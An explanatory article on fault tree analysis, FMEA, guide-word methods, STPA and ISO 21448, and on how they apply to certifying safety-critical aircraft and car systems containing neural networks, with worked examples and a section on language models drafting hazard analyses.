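# Fault tree and hazard analysis for certifying machine-learned software in safety-critical systems

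## What fault trees and hazard analyses do

Fault tree analysis is a method for working out how a system could cause a particular unwanted event, and how probable that event is. The analyst puts the event at the top of a diagram and traces its possible causes down to failures of individual parts. Fault tree analysis is one kind of hazard analysis, which covers any systematic way of listing a system's hazards (states that can lead to harm), their causes and their severity. Aircraft makers, nuclear operators and weapon programmes use these methods to argue, before a system enters service, that it is safe enough to use. Engineers devised the methods for relays, valves and wiring, and later adapted them to include software written by people. Some newer systems contain a neural network or another trained model, whose behaviour nobody wrote down, and it is an open question how far the methods can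 apply to these systems.

Fault tree analysis began in the early 1960s with a US Air Force study of the launch controls of the Minuteman nuclear missile. H. A. Watson, who worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, devised the method's basic form for that study, according to EBSCO's *Fault tree analysis (FTA)*. Bell issued its report in September 1962. The following year, Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* assigned seven contractors to draw fault trees for their own equipment, and an integrating contractor would merge these into trees for the whole weapon. The aim was to calculate the probabilities of an inadvertent launch and a faulty launch, identify the failures that contributed too much to either, and recommend corrections.

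Boeing then adapted the technique to aircraft, including its supersonic transport project. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission followed, teaching fault trees to more than 200 of its staff and contractors from 1975. The course text became the standard manual, *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981). The method now has an international standard, IEC 61025.

### Gates, basic events and cut sets

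The unwanted event at the head of the tree is the top event. Vesely and colleagues warn that a top event that is too general makes the analysis unmanageable, and one that is too specific gives too narrow a view of the system. Their examples of top events range from the crash of an airliner to a car that does not start when the driver turns the key. The Minuteman analysts covered their entire system with only three trees, for inadvertent programmed launch, accidental motor ignition and faulty launch. Starting from failure is partly a practical choice, because people will agree that a crash is a failure but can argue for a long time about whether an aircraft is a success.

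Below the top event, logic gates connect each event to its causes. The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one of its inputs occurs, and the output of an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a booklet for designers and managers, gives a rule for choosing between them. If an event would by itself cause the event above it, the analyst uses an OR gate. Otherwise, the analyst works out which events are necessary and sufficient to cause the event above and joins them with an AND gate. For example, an OR gate under "the valve is closed" might join a hardware fault, a human error and a test in progress, since any of these is enough. An AND gate under "all on-site DC power has failed" might join the failures of two diesel generators and a battery.

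The analyst stops at basic events, which are failures assigned a probability and not broken down further. Where to stop depends partly on the available data. Under Boeing's Minuteman plan, contractors were to go down to the level at which they could readily substantiate a probability. For a small component, this usually means a failure rate from service records or laboratory tests.

A small fault tree, with loss of cooling flow as its top event, illustrates the arithmetic. Suppose two pumps supply cooling fluid through one shared valve, and either pump is enough on its own. Each pump fails with probability 10⁻⁴ per flight, and the valve sticks shut with probability 10⁻⁷ per flight.

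```
Loss of cooling flow (top event)          about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷
└── OR
    ├── Shared valve sticks shut          10⁻⁷
    └── Both pumps fail                   10⁻⁸
        └── AND
            ├── Pump A fails              10⁻⁴
            └── Pump B fails              10⁻⁴
```

The AND gate multiplies the probabilities of its inputs, so both pumps fail on the same flight with probability 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. The OR gate adds the probabilities of its inputs, apart from a negligible correction for the case where both occur, so the top event has probability 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁸ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per flight. The multiplication is valid only if the pumps fail independently, with no common cause, such as contaminated fluid, that could stop both.

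A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event, and it is minimal if removing any event would leave a set that no longer does. This tree has two minimal cut sets: the valve alone, and the two pumps together. The valve accounts for about 91 per cent of the top event's probability, even though it is a thousand times more reliable than either pump. Making both pumps ten times as reliable would lower that probability only from 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ to about 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, while the same improvement to the valve would lower it to 2 × 10⁻⁸.

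Engineers often value this kind of result more than the overall probability. In a worked example from the Boeing booklet, analysts modelled the loss of steering and directional control on take-off for a hypothetical large aircraft. The initial design gave 0.012 occurrences per 100,000 hours. The dominant paths involved failures such as loose parts jamming the rudder-pedal linkage, and five design changes aimed at those paths reduced the rate to 0.0043. Real trees are too large to search by eye, so analysts use computers to find the dominant paths. Boeing estimates that a tree with 100 gates typically has thousands of failure paths and one with 200 has millions.

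A fault tree covers only the faults that the analyst judged most credible. As Vesely and colleagues stress, it does not model everything that could go wrong with a system, or even every possible cause of its top event. It is primarily a qualitative model. Analysts can add numbers such as failure rates, but if the diagram is wrong, the answer will be wrong even when the rates are accurate.

### Severity and the failure budget

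Whether a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ is acceptable depends on how much the loss of cooling matters. In civil aviation, engineers judge this in a functional hazard assessment, early in a design and before the detailed analysis. For each function of the aircraft, they ask what would happen if it were lost or went wrong, in each phase of flight and in combination with other losses. They call the resulting hazards failure conditions. The list can be short even for complicated equipment. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in wind that can bring down an aircraft near the ground. Its software may be complex, but its only potential failures are false alerts, misleading information and loss of the prediction.

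Each failure condition then gets a severity class, which sets the failure budget, the highest probability allowed for that condition. The current classes and limits for large aircraft are in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory document on complying with the aircraft systems regulation.

| Severity class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
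| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, distress and possibly injuries among passengers | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too burdened to perform reliably, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ |
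| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

"Hazardous" is the name of one severity class, but a hazard can belong to any class. For minor conditions, the FAA asks for no calculation because ordinary industry practice already meets the limit. For hazardous and catastrophic conditions, it normally expects a detailed analysis that includes both a reasoned account of the design and calculations.

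The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The British authorities took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a target of 10⁻⁷ for all catastrophic system failures together. Checking the sum over every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, which is 10⁻⁹. The FAA has kept the number because service experience with it has been acceptable, and says that it is not a goal or a forecast for accident rates. A calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ is not sufficient if experience indicates that the catastrophic failure can happen.

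Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however improbable that failure is. For this purpose, the FAA counts any group of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that the failures are independent.

If the average flight lasts four hours, the pump example's 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per flight comes to about 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. That is within the budget if loss of cooling is hazardous. If loss of cooling is catastrophic, the design fails for two reasons, because the figure is nearly thirty times too high and because the valve can cause the event alone. A valve with a failure probability of 10⁻¹² would make the figure acceptable, but it could still cause the event alone. The better remedy is to add a second, independent valve in a parallel pipe. Both valves would then have to stick, with probability 10⁻¹⁴, so almost all the remaining risk would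 come from the pumps, at 10⁻⁸ per flight, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. This is just acceptable, as the FAA allows a factor of three in reading "on the order of 10⁻⁹".

Designers also run the calculation in the other direction, dividing the budget for the top event down the tree so that each pump and valve has a target before anyone chooses or builds the part. They can then ask a pump's supplier for evidence that the pump meets its target. The equivalent request for a computer program is harder to define.

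### Random and systematic failure

Pumps fail because seals wear, bearings crack and motors burn out. Nobody can predict when a particular pump will fail, but a large population of similar pumps in similar service will fail at a fairly steady rate. These failures are called random, and the arithmetic of fault trees was designed for them. In the ground rules of its 1963 plan, Boeing assumed that all failures would occur "in a random manner".

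A systematic failure is built into the design and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Suppose a program for controlling the pumps mishandles negative temperatures and shuts both pumps down at −1 °C. It will do so on every aircraft of the type, however long the aircraft has been in service. A second computer running the same program would fail in the same way. The FAA calls the programmer's mistake an error, meaning a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. An error may cause a failure but is not itself a failure.

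One could still define a rate for such a program as how often the aircraft meets the conditions that trigger the fault. But nobody knows what the remaining faults are. If the engineers knew that −1 °C was a trigger, they would correct the program, and they have no table of service records that gives the frequency of mistakes they have not found.

Aviation therefore gives hardware a numerical failure budget and software a development assurance level, a grade from A to E that sets how rigorously its developers must work. A function is usually developed to level A if its failure would be catastrophic, B if hazardous, C if major, D if minor, and E if it would have no effect on safety. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, notes that the guidelines for software deliberately avoid quantitative reliability and failure probability, and concentrate on finding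 and correcting development errors.

The FAA says it takes this approach because exhaustive testing is no longer possible. Engineers could once catch design mistakes in a simple system by testing all its states or inspecting it directly. An integrated system that performs complex functions has too many states to test, and often too many to list. Development assurance relies instead on evidence about the development work. Developers must show that the requirements are complete and correct, that the design meets them, and that the code implements the design. For level A software, DO-178, the industry standard for airborne software, calls for tests showing, among other things, that each condition in a decision in the code can by itself change the decision's outcome.

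An assurance level corresponds to a probability only by convention. When European regulators proposed to amend their guidance in 2016, Airbus objected that the draft treated assurance levels as if they were safety objectives. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, partly accepted the comment but held that, for development errors, the objective "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the development process, for example level A. Level A does not mean that a program has been shown to fail less than once in a billion hours, and the fault tree has no measured failure rate for the program as it does for the pumps and the valve.

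The arrangement has worked because conventional software follows explicit instructions, and people wrote those instructions to satisfy requirements that others can read. A reviewer can take a requirement, find the code that implements it and check that the code satisfies it.

### Learned components

A trained model does not have this property. According to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aircraft, railway and car industries, data determine the behaviour of a machine-learned component, whereas instructions determine that of a classical algorithm.

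In supervised learning, the form closest to use in certified systems, developers collect examples that each pair an input with the output they want. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs come close to the desired ones. A neural network may have millions of parameters, and no single one corresponds to a requirement. Offline training ends before the system enters service, and the parameters stay fixed from then on.

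A machine-learned model rarely works alone. The running example in Pai's paper is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a part of the airport closed to it. Software prepares images from a forward-facing camera, a neural network classifies each image by whether it contains a No Entry sign, and further software confirms a sign if enough of twelve successive results agree. Pai treats the network, its hardware and the processing before and after it as one part of the system, a learned component. This boundary makes sense because missing a sign in one image is harmless if the network detects it in the next eleven.

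Developers also have to state the component's operating domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work, including the airports, light, weather, speeds and distances. The training and test examples are both samples from this domain. Developers keep the test examples out of training to see how the model handles new inputs. The share of wrong answers on the test examples estimates the generalisation error, which is the model's error on unseen inputs from the whole domain. The estimate depends on how well the test examples represent the domain. A test set with no photographs taken in fog gives no evidence about how the model performs in fog, even if the stated domain includes it. A good score is also little evidence of how the model will perform at an airport whose signs look different from all those in the test.

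Delseny and colleagues trace the remaining error to several sources. The chosen type of model may be unable to represent the true relation between inputs and outputs. The training set is a finite sample and may lead to the wrong model of that type. The training algorithm may also fail to find the best model available. None of these is a mistake like the pump program's mishandling of negative temperatures. Even a team that follows its process perfectly generally expects its model to be wrong on some inputs.

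Once training is over and its parameters are frozen, a neural network is a fixed mathematical function that always gives the same output for the same input, so it does not fail at random as a pump does. As Pai points out, its errors are systematic, so if it gets an image wrong today, it will get that image wrong on every later occasion. Chance enters earlier, through the sampling of the data and often through the training procedure, and Delseny and colleagues describe learning algorithms as fundamentally stochastic. The errors may still look erratic from the cockpit because successive camera images are almost never identical, but that variation comes from the scene and the camera.

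A failure probability can still be defined for such a network, provided one is clear about what is random. Pai does it by adding up the probabilities of all the inputs that the network gets wrong:

P(failure) = Σ P(x) · w(x)

Here x runs over the possible inputs, P(x) is the probability of meeting input x in use, and w(x) is 1 if the network's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. The network determines w but not P, which depends on where the network is used. For example, a sign detector that fails on every image with the sun low behind the sign, and on no others, would have a failure probability of 0.001 per image at an airport where one image in a thousand is like that. At an airport where one in twenty is like that, the same network would have a failure probability of 0.05.

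The established methods are difficult to apply to a neural network. A pump's failure rate depends on how it is used, but engineers can estimate it because they know the stresses that wear the pump out and have service records for similar pumps. For a network, they would need to know how often each kind of input will occur and which kinds the network gets wrong, and the second is usually as hard to determine as the triggers of an undiscovered software fault. Assigning the network a single failure rate, as if it were hardware, hides the assumptions made about both. If the network is treated as software instead, developers can write and check the code that runs it to level A, since that code is mostly multiplication and addition. They would still learn almost nothing about whether the network recognises a sign, because that ability depends on parameters learned from data. Pai expects regulators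 to require both an assurance level and a numerical budget for the same learned component, a combination that aviation has not previously required of software.

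## Listing the hazards of a system with a learned component

Before drawing fault trees, analysts have to decide which events belong at the top. In aviation, a functional hazard assessment supplies a first list. Other methods go into more detail and also look for causes. They differ mainly in whether the analyst starts from a single part, a signal passing between parts, or the control of the whole system.

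One example is a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians. A neural network examines each image from a forward-facing camera, marks any pedestrians and estimates their distance. A short program confirms a pedestrian once the network has marked one in three successive images, then passes the distance to a braking controller, which is conventional code. The controller applies the brakes if it calculates that the car will otherwise hit the person. The image preparation, the network and the confirmation program together form the learned component, or "the detector" for short.

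### Working up from the parts

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a list of parts. For each part, the analyst writes down its function, the ways it could fail (failure modes), and each failure's possible causes and effect on the rest of the system. An effect at one level becomes a failure mode at the next level up, until the analysis reaches the whole vehicle.

Many versions also rank the failures. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) ranked the failures of a collision avoidance system with a radar and a camera. They scored each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and how hard it would be to detect during development, then multiplied the three scores. A failure to switch from automatic to manual braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 out of a possible 125. An attacker impersonating a sensor was rated equally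 severe but scored 5 × 1 × 3 = 15.

An FMEA of the pedestrian detector would have rows for a cracked lens, a broken cable, a processor that resets and a memory fault that alters one of the network's parameters. The method handles these well, and service records can supply failure rates for many of them. For the network itself, the analyst can easily list "misses a pedestrian" as a failure mode but has little to put in the column for causes. In the table by Sulaman and colleagues, 17 of the 21 rows give a software defect as a cause or possible cause, but a network can miss a pedestrian without any such defect.

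The scores also lack a firm basis for a neural network, because nobody knows which kinds of pedestrian it misses. Sulaman and colleagues gave erroneous object detection 18 points, one of the lowest scores in their table, but they assumed a simple object detection system. An analyst who copied that score for a neural network would put the least understood part of the car near the bottom of the list.

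FMEA also considers one cause at a time. If the detector works at dusk and works with a wet lens, but fails when the lens is wet at dusk, neither row will show the failure.

### Guide words

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from what the design is supposed to do. Engineers developed the method in the 1960s, and the chemical industry uses it widely. A team of five or six people, with a leader, applies a standard set of guide words, such as "more", "less" and "reverse", to each intended flow or function in the design. When the team applies "reverse" to a coolant pipe, they ask what could make the coolant flow backwards and what would happen if it did.

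SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) adapts the idea to software by applying guide words to the services or data that one component supplies to another. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) lists five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. Applying them to the detector's output might produce the following entries.

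| Guide word | Deviation | How it could happen with every part working |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The detector reports nobody when a person is in the road | The person is carrying a large box, and few training images resemble this |
| Commission | The detector reports a person when the road is clear | The bus ahead has a life-size photograph of a person on its back |
| Early | The detector reports a person before braking is appropriate | The person is still on the pavement, waiting to cross |
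| Late | The detector reports a person after the last point at which the car could stop | The network marks the person in two images out of three, so confirmation takes too long |
| Value | The detector reports the wrong distance | The network takes a nearby child for an adult further away |

None of these entries requires a broken part, because the guide words describe the output without specifying a cause. The guide words are therefore better suited than FMEA to a learned component. They also take little effort to apply, because the detector has only one output.

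Each word covers too much. "Omission" includes every pedestrian the network could ever miss, but doesn't help the team work out which pedestrians those are. Fenn and colleagues say that analysts may need guidance on interpreting the words for machine learning, and perhaps additional words, but leave this to future work. One additional word could cover inputs outside the operating domain, since a network given a meaningless image still returns an answer in the usual format.

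Analysts can also identify a deviation only if they know the intended behavior. The design may say only that the detector shall detect pedestrians, while the training images and their labels determine in practice who counts as a pedestrian. If the labels leave out people in wheelchairs, the team can find the omission only by examining the labels, which are not among the car's signals.

### STPA

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) lets the analyst include the labels. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it from a theory of accidents in which safety is a control problem. In this theory, accidents can result from broken components or from interactions between components that each behave as designed.

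*Identify Safety Issues in Integration of Complex Digital Systems*, a 2020 report for the FAA by Wilkinson, Hall and colleagues, including Leveson, describes a 2008 accident to a Qantas Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia. A faulty sensor unit sent spikes of false data about the wing's angle to the airflow, and the flight control system acted on the data and pitched the aircraft down abruptly. Fifty-three people went to hospital, 12 of them seriously injured. An FMEA could have listed the sensor unit's failure, but the larger problem was that the flight control system did not adequately check whether the data were reasonable. Wilkinson and colleagues say that in accidents of this type, the downstream components typically meet their requirements, so the fault lies in incomplete requirements.

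Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out four steps for hazard analysis in the *STPA Handbook*. In the first, the analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the car, the losses are death, injury and damage to property. One hazard is that the car gets too close to a person to stop in time. Another is that it brakes so sharply that the vehicle behind cannot avoid it.

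The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and with what feedback. A conventional analysis might stop at the car and its driver. With a learned component, it makes sense to continue to the people and processes that determine how the component behaves. The main links would be these:

| Controller | Control action | What it controls | Feedback |
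|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Brake, steer, switch the system off | Car | View of the road, warnings |
| Braking controller | Apply and release the brakes | Car | Detector output, speed |
| Development team | Choose images, write labelling instructions | Training and test data | Samples of labelled images |
| Development team | Retrain the network and release a new version | Detector | Test scores, images and crash reports from cars in use |

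In the third step, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions by checking each action for four types of error. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) lists these as not providing the action, providing it when it is hazardous, providing it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. The same checks work for a brake command and for the release of a retrained network.

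| Type | Brake command | Release of a retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The controller does not brake when a person is in the car's path | The team releases no correction after reports of missed pedestrians |
| Provided | The controller brakes hard on a clear road with a vehicle close behind | The team releases a version that is worse at detecting children |
| Wrong time or order | The controller brakes too late to stop | The team releases the new version before testing it with the camera now fitted to the car |
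| Wrong duration | The controller releases the brakes because the detector loses the person for a few images | Not applicable, as a release has no duration |

The fourth step is to work out loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could happen. In the first entry, the controller does not brake. Suppose the labellers had instructions to mark every person who is standing or walking. They followed the instructions and left people in wheelchairs unmarked, so the network learned to treat wheelchair users as background. They labelled the test images in the same way, so the network's test score counts each missed wheelchair user as a correct answer. When a wheelchair user crosses in front of the car, the camera, the processor and the network all work as built, but the detector reports nobody, so the controller does not brake, as designed.

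Engineers call this a functional insufficiency, which is a hazardous output from a component that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. Component-failure methods are not designed to capture it because nothing has broken. An FMEA might still include the row "misses a pedestrian", but analysts would look for the causes in the car, while this cause is a sentence in a document the development team wrote.

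Retraining could perpetuate the problem. Suppose the cars send images back only when the detector confirms a pedestrian or the driver brakes hard. If the detector misses a wheelchair user and the driver steers around them without braking hard, the team never sees the image. If the team also uses the current network to draft labels for new images, the next version will learn to repeat the current one's mistakes. This scenario leads to two requirements that can be checked. The labelling instructions must cover everyone on or near the road, and the cars must send back a random sample of images regardless of what the detector reported.

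Qi and colleagues found 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components, of which only two modelled development as well as operation. Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for data preparation, training and evaluation, and covers individual layers of the network. They applied it to an emergency braking system trained by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The unsafe control actions they found included an incomplete reward function and a wrong training setting, which a diagram of the car would not show.

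The evidence that DeepSTPA is better than ordinary STPA is thin. It consists of the authors' own table, which rates ordinary STPA as identifying hazards "partially" and DeepSTPA as doing so "comprehensively" but taking more time. Some of the resulting requirements are also too general to be much use. For example, most machine learning teams already "apply data augmentation techniques", and an inspector could not tell from that requirement whether a team had done enough.

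*RL-STPA* (2026) reinterprets the steps of STPA for neural networks that control a system directly. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies them to the most capable general-purpose models, on the grounds that hazards can arise from the system around a model as well as from inside it.

All these versions of STPA are limited to worst-case analysis and give no probabilities. A detector that misses one pedestrian in ten gets the same entry in the table of unsafe control actions as one that misses one in ten million. A learned component is bound to make some errors, so developers most need to know how often it makes them.

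### How the methods compare

Sulaman and colleagues point out that many favourable reports on STPA come from the people who developed it. For instance, Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with the standard aviation safety assessment process on an aircraft's wheel brakes, and concluded that STPA found hazards the standard process omitted. Some comparisons are more independent, but they are small.

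In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), 21 students worked in three groups of seven. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA once, on a different system each time: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The experimenters counted the software safety requirements in the nine resulting reports.

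| Method | Average share of all requirements reported | Average share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA came out ahead even per minute of work, though only slightly ahead of FMEA. The differences in the share of requirements were statistically significant, but what they measure is less clear. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call this share "recall", but they had no independent list of the requirements that the students should have found. The three shares add up to exactly 100 per cent, so if two groups reported the same requirement, the total apparently counted it twice. A group could therefore raise its score by writing a longer list. Fault trees were also at a disadvantage, because each one covers a single top event and is not meant to generate requirements.

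The study by Sulaman and colleagues is closer to the pedestrian example, and its result is less favourable to STPA. One author had already applied STPA to the collision avoidance system, and a second applied FMEA without looking at the STPA results. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, in about the same time. After matching the lists, the authors counted 30 distinct hazards and concluded that the methods gave similar results. Their matching table shows 11 hazards that only STPA found and 8 that only FMEA found, though their text gives 9 for STPA.

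Three of the hazards found only by STPA involved unwanted automatic braking. STPA is well suited to finding these because analysts ask when providing an action would be hazardous. Only FMEA identified an attacker impersonating a sensor. However, each method had only one analyst, so the differences may be due to the people rather than the methods. Matching the hazards across the two analyses also required judgement. "Erroneous radar and camera" is listed as found only by FMEA, and incorrect input from the object detection system as found only by STPA, but they seem to be much the same hazard.

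*Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries* (2018), a presentation to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes a different kind of test. Analysts applied STPA to a control system that had once caused trouble without any component failing. They had not been told about the event, but they identified the problem. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only one event.

These studies give fairly good evidence that STPA finds some hazards that FMEA and fault trees miss, and the Sulaman study suggests that the reverse is also true. They do not show how much better one method is than another, and none of the systems in the two counted comparisons was chosen to test a learned component.

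### Why engineers keep the older methods

The older methods have some advantages over STPA, even if STPA finds more hazards. Each row of an FMEA concerns an identifiable part, and the row for a broken camera cable can go into a fault tree as a basic event with a measured failure rate. STPA has no step for ranking hazards by severity, as Sulaman and colleagues note, and without severities and probabilities an applicant cannot show that a design meets its failure budget. Neither approach has as clear an advantage in traceability. FMEA links an effect to a part, while STPA links each requirement to a hazard and a loss. STPA's links are more useful when the cause is a labelling instruction.

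Regulators also know the older methods well, and their guidance assumes that failure conditions have assigned probabilities. This may change. Specialists from the FAA, EASA, NASA and other bodies have jointly evaluated STPA for aircraft development and certification, and the 2018 presentation to the NRC listed an SAE document on using STPA for civil aircraft.

For the braking car, the sensible course is to use FMEA for the hardware, guide words for the detector's output, and STPA for the interactions and the development process. The Electric Power Research Institute, the nuclear industry's research body in the United States, compared six approaches to hazard analysis and similarly concluded that no single method was sufficient, according to an NRC meeting record.

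### Drafts by language models

Using several methods takes time, especially when one of them is STPA, which *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes as labour-intensive and dependent on experts. The paper proposes using language models to support STPA for systems that use machine learning. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) also uses language models to fill in repetitive parts of the analysis, which might reduce engineers' workload and make the results more consistent.

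Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, say that a language model drafting a hazard analysis may cite a safety standard that does not exist, write a requirement too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe", or leave no record of which prompt produced which result. Their tool addresses part of this by dividing the work between the model and conventional code. The model writes the losses, hazards and control structure. The code then creates an empty entry for every combination of controller, control action and type of error, and the model must fill each entry or explain why it does not apply. Further checks look for vague wording and unverified standards. The tool will not produce a report for distribution until the draft passes the checks or an engineer gives a written reason for overriding them.

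Code creates the table's entries from the control structure, so the model cannot skip a cell. Five controllers with three actions each, and four ways each action can be unsafe, give 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 entries. But if the model leaves the labelling instructions out of the control structure, the code will create no entries for them, and every check can still pass. In tests with models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. A larger number may mean a more thorough analysis, or only that the model divided the system into smaller pieces.

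Tetteh and colleagues also had the tool analyse its own design, and checked how many of their 29 safety principles for such tools appeared in the result. A pair of stronger models recovered 26 and a weaker pair 15, so the result depended heavily on the choice of models. These figures don't measure what share of hazards a model misses. To measure that, researchers would have to compare a model's draft with the hazards that experts found in the same system, and even matching the two lists is difficult. When the tool first compared drafts from different models, it reported total disagreement because the drafts used different names for the same controllers. A later version matched items by the words they shared, but its match rate was still 43 to 61 percentage points lower than that of a comparison by meaning.

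## Judging whether the hazard list is complete

A fault tree can give a probability only for events that analysts have included. Suppose they find ten ways the braking car could hit a pedestrian and use a fault tree to calculate a total probability of 10⁻⁷ per hour of driving. If they missed an eleventh way, with a probability of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the true total is about a hundred times higher, but the calculation would not show this.

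Any system's hazard list can have omissions, but a learned component makes them more likely. Testers of conventional code can use its branches to divide the possible inputs into groups, such as rain and no rain, so that the program treats all inputs within a group alike. A neural network learns from examples and has no such branches, and its errors can cluster in groups of inputs that no engineer has thought of.

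In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman writes that his team found an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain and no construction zones.

Combinations of ordinary things also create hazards. A car should stop and then go if a pedestrian is resting a hand on a fixed stop sign, but it should stay stopped if a construction worker is holding the sign. The training data may include plenty of people, poles and stop signs but few examples of a worker holding a sign. Analysts cannot list every combination, since just twenty yes-or-no features of a scene give more than a million. Distribution shift also adds hazards after the analysts have finished, for instance when a new kind of scooter becomes popular.

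### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 is a car industry standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, an area called "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It complements ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions. The central concept of ISO 21448 is the functional insufficiency, such as the detector's failure to detect wheelchair users, described above. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the standard recognises two types: insufficiencies of specification, which are gaps in the requirements, and performance insufficiencies, which are limits on what the technology can do.

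*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions* (2024) gives an example of a specification insufficiency, a driving system that cannot handle uncommon motorway signs because its specification left them out. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) gives an example of a performance insufficiency, an object detector that misses too many obstacles. Either type can have no effect until a triggering condition occurs, a combination of circumstances, such as a wet lens at dusk, that produces the hazardous output. Testers can find a performance insufficiency by testing the system against its specification, but a gap in the specification is likely to be in the tests as well.

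ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas. For the pedestrian detector, they might contain the following.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a person crosses in daylight, and tests show that the car stops | Area 2: a person crosses at dusk, and the team knows that a wet lens can hide them |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a person crosses in a carnival costume, which nobody has tested, and the car would stop | Area 3: a person crosses pushing a wardrobe on a trolley, which nobody has tested, and the car would not stop |

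The aim is to shrink areas 2 and 3. When testers discover a hazardous scenario, it moves from area 3 to area 2, and when developers fix the problem, it moves to area 1. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian braking system much like the one in the example, describes the procedure. Developers first verify that the system handles the known hazardous scenarios. They then search for unknown ones and estimate how likely the car is to encounter any that remain. If that likelihood is too high, they change the system and repeat the process.

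The number of hazardous scenarios found is a poor measure of progress. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic* (2024) points out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A team could find a thousand hazardous scenarios that each occur once a century and miss one that occurs every wet evening. Changes to the software can also create new hazardous scenarios while removing old ones.

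The standard is less helpful on when to stop. It suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but does not supply the number or probability of hazardous scenarios, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023). *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) also criticises the standard's definitions as circular, because they explain hazardous behaviour in terms of functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and define both of those in terms of hazardous behaviour. Before counting hazardous scenarios, the developer and the assessor should therefore agree on a concrete test for hazardous behaviour, such as passing within a metre of a person at more than walking pace.

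### Estimating what nobody has seen

It may seem impossible to estimate how many hazards are missing from a list, but a log of past events contains some evidence. The usual method comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, and dates from their attempts to break the German Enigma cipher, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). It uses the number of types that have appeared exactly once:

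P(next event is of a new type) ≈ N₁ / n

The chance that the next hazardous event will be of a new type is about N₁/n, where n is the number of events in the log and N₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. If a fleet's engineers have logged 2,000 hazardous events and sorted them into types, and 12 types appear once, the chance is about 12/2,000, or 0.6 per cent.

This works because 12 of the 2,000 events in the log are the only ones of their type. If the events had arrived in a random order, the last one would have had a 12 in 2,000 chance of being one of these, and so of being new. The estimate is slightly too high on average, because it is based on 1,999 earlier events instead of 2,000, but *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that this bias falls as 1/n. Chance matters more, since a count of 12 could easily have been 8 or 16, which would give 0.4 or 0.8 per cent.

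The result is a share of hazardous events, so the analyst has to convert it into a rate. If the fleet logged those 2,000 events over 10 million miles, it can expect a new type about once every 830,000 miles. The estimate also does not give the number of unseen types. Ecologists put a lower bound on that number with a formula devised by Anne Chao, N₁²/(2N₂), where N₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. If nine types appeared twice, there are probably at least 12²/(2 × 9) = 8 unseen types, but there could be thousands of very rare ones. Neither figure indicates how severe the unseen hazards are.

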